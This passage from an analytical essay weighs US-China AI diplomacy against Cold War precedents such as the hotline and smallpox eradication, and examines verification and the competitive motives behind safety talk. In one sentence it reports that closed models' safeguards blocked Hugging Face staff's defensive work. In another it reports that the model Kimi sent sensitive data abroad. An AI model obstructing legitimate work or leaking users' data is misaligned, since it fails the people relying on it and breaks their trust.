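| | Small cost | Large cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly a shared danger | The hotline, the accident measures and the AI incident channel (agreed) | International control of atomic energy and a joint AI slowdown (not agreed); smallpox eradication (agreed) |
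| Mainly who gets what | Tariff cuts on non-sensitive goods (agreed in outline) | Missile totals (nearly ten years, never ratified); missile defences (agreed in 1972); AI chips (in dispute) |

At the same summits where they discussed AI, the United States and China worked out a framework for cutting tariffs on about $30 billion worth of each other's goods, with farm products and holiday decorations among the candidates. The tariff framework is a useful comparison because it has nothing to do with catastrophe. George Chen, a consultant Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, said of farm trade that both sides might want to start with something relatively easy, which could also build trust. The same reasoning would explain the incident channel.

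Governments have made little progress on the more demanding measures against shared AI dangers. Amodei asked the Security Council to begin with agreements that any country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's promises, and after that a global alert system. The United States and China started with a two-country version of the alert system, the last item on his list and probably the least demanding.

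The eradication of smallpox is evidence on the other side. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine to a worldwide campaign against the disease, and an American doctor led the campaign at the World Health Organization. Eradication took more than a decade and a great deal of money and work. But nobody's military position depended on the result, and both superpowers could stop vaccinating their own people once the disease was gone.

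The sacrifices an agreement requires are also hard to separate from its effect on relative power, because the largest sacrifice is often the advantage that one rival gives up. The hotline was acceptable more because it gave neither side an edge than because teleprinters were cheap. A slowdown that preserved America's lead would require China to give up far more than research time. So saying that rivals agreed because they had to give up little partly means that the agreement didn't change their relative power. The smallpox campaign suggests that rivals will sometimes spend a good deal on such agreements, although one case from public health can't show that they would do so for AI.

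Vagueness is harder to excuse. In the 1971 agreement, each superpower promised to improve its safeguards only "as it deems necessary", and the events of 1979 and 1983 show how much such wording allows. An AI incident is even harder to define than a nuclear one, and Washington and Beijing can agree that AI must stay under control while meaning different things by it. Brown reports that China's spy chief warned in September that AI could fuel "cognitive" warfare against the government and threaten ideological stability. Beijing might therefore treat a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party as a security incident, while Washington would consider it free speech.

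A weak promise can still be useful if breaking it brings little advantage. A government that ignores the hotline in a crisis mostly endangers itself, so the hotline needs no inspectors. But an army that secretly lets AI choose its targets might win battles, and foreign observers couldn't easily tell whether an officer had really made the decision. The agreement reached in Shenzhen therefore needs verification much more than the hotline does, but verifying it would be very difficult.

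### Talk of safety as a competitive weapon

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry was asked about it and warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) adds that the state-run Global Times dismissed the essay as a disguised attempt to hold China back. Amodei had made this charge easy by asking for both a global slowdown and continued chip limits. A Chinese reader could see this as a leading company asking its rivals to slow down and its government to keep chips from them.

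Some American critics were just as suspicious. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower pace. Roytburg observed that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI want would require extensive testing and verification, which a few rich companies can manage most easily. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his staff had tried to use closed American models to defend themselves against OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards got in the way, so they used an open Chinese model instead.

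Bessent's warnings about open Chinese models can also serve two purposes, because the danger of misuse is real and these cheap models are among the main competitors of the American companies. He told Axios that some were 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as American models, had no guardrails, and could spread anywhere in the world. He thought Beijing had begun to see the danger too, after the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. After Shenzhen he treated the shared danger as a reason to win the race, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

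China uses the language of cooperation in a similar way. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and promised to share AI with the developing world. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". This was a thinly veiled reference to American chip controls, and loosening them was one of Xi's main requests in Washington that week. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that before the talks, China had also dismissed American claims that Chinese developers were extracting capabilities from American models.

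The speakers may still be sincere, since a person can fear a catastrophe and also notice that the remedy would be good for business. Their motives are hard to observe, but it is easier to see who would bear the burden of their proposals. Anthropic's evaluators and its 14-day wait bind Anthropic first, so they are better evidence of real concern than its request for limits on Chinese chips. The incident channel places the same demands on both governments. A Chinese offer to slow down China's own laboratories, or an American offer to exchange some chip limits for inspections, would be stronger evidence still, but neither was among the announced results of the three summits.
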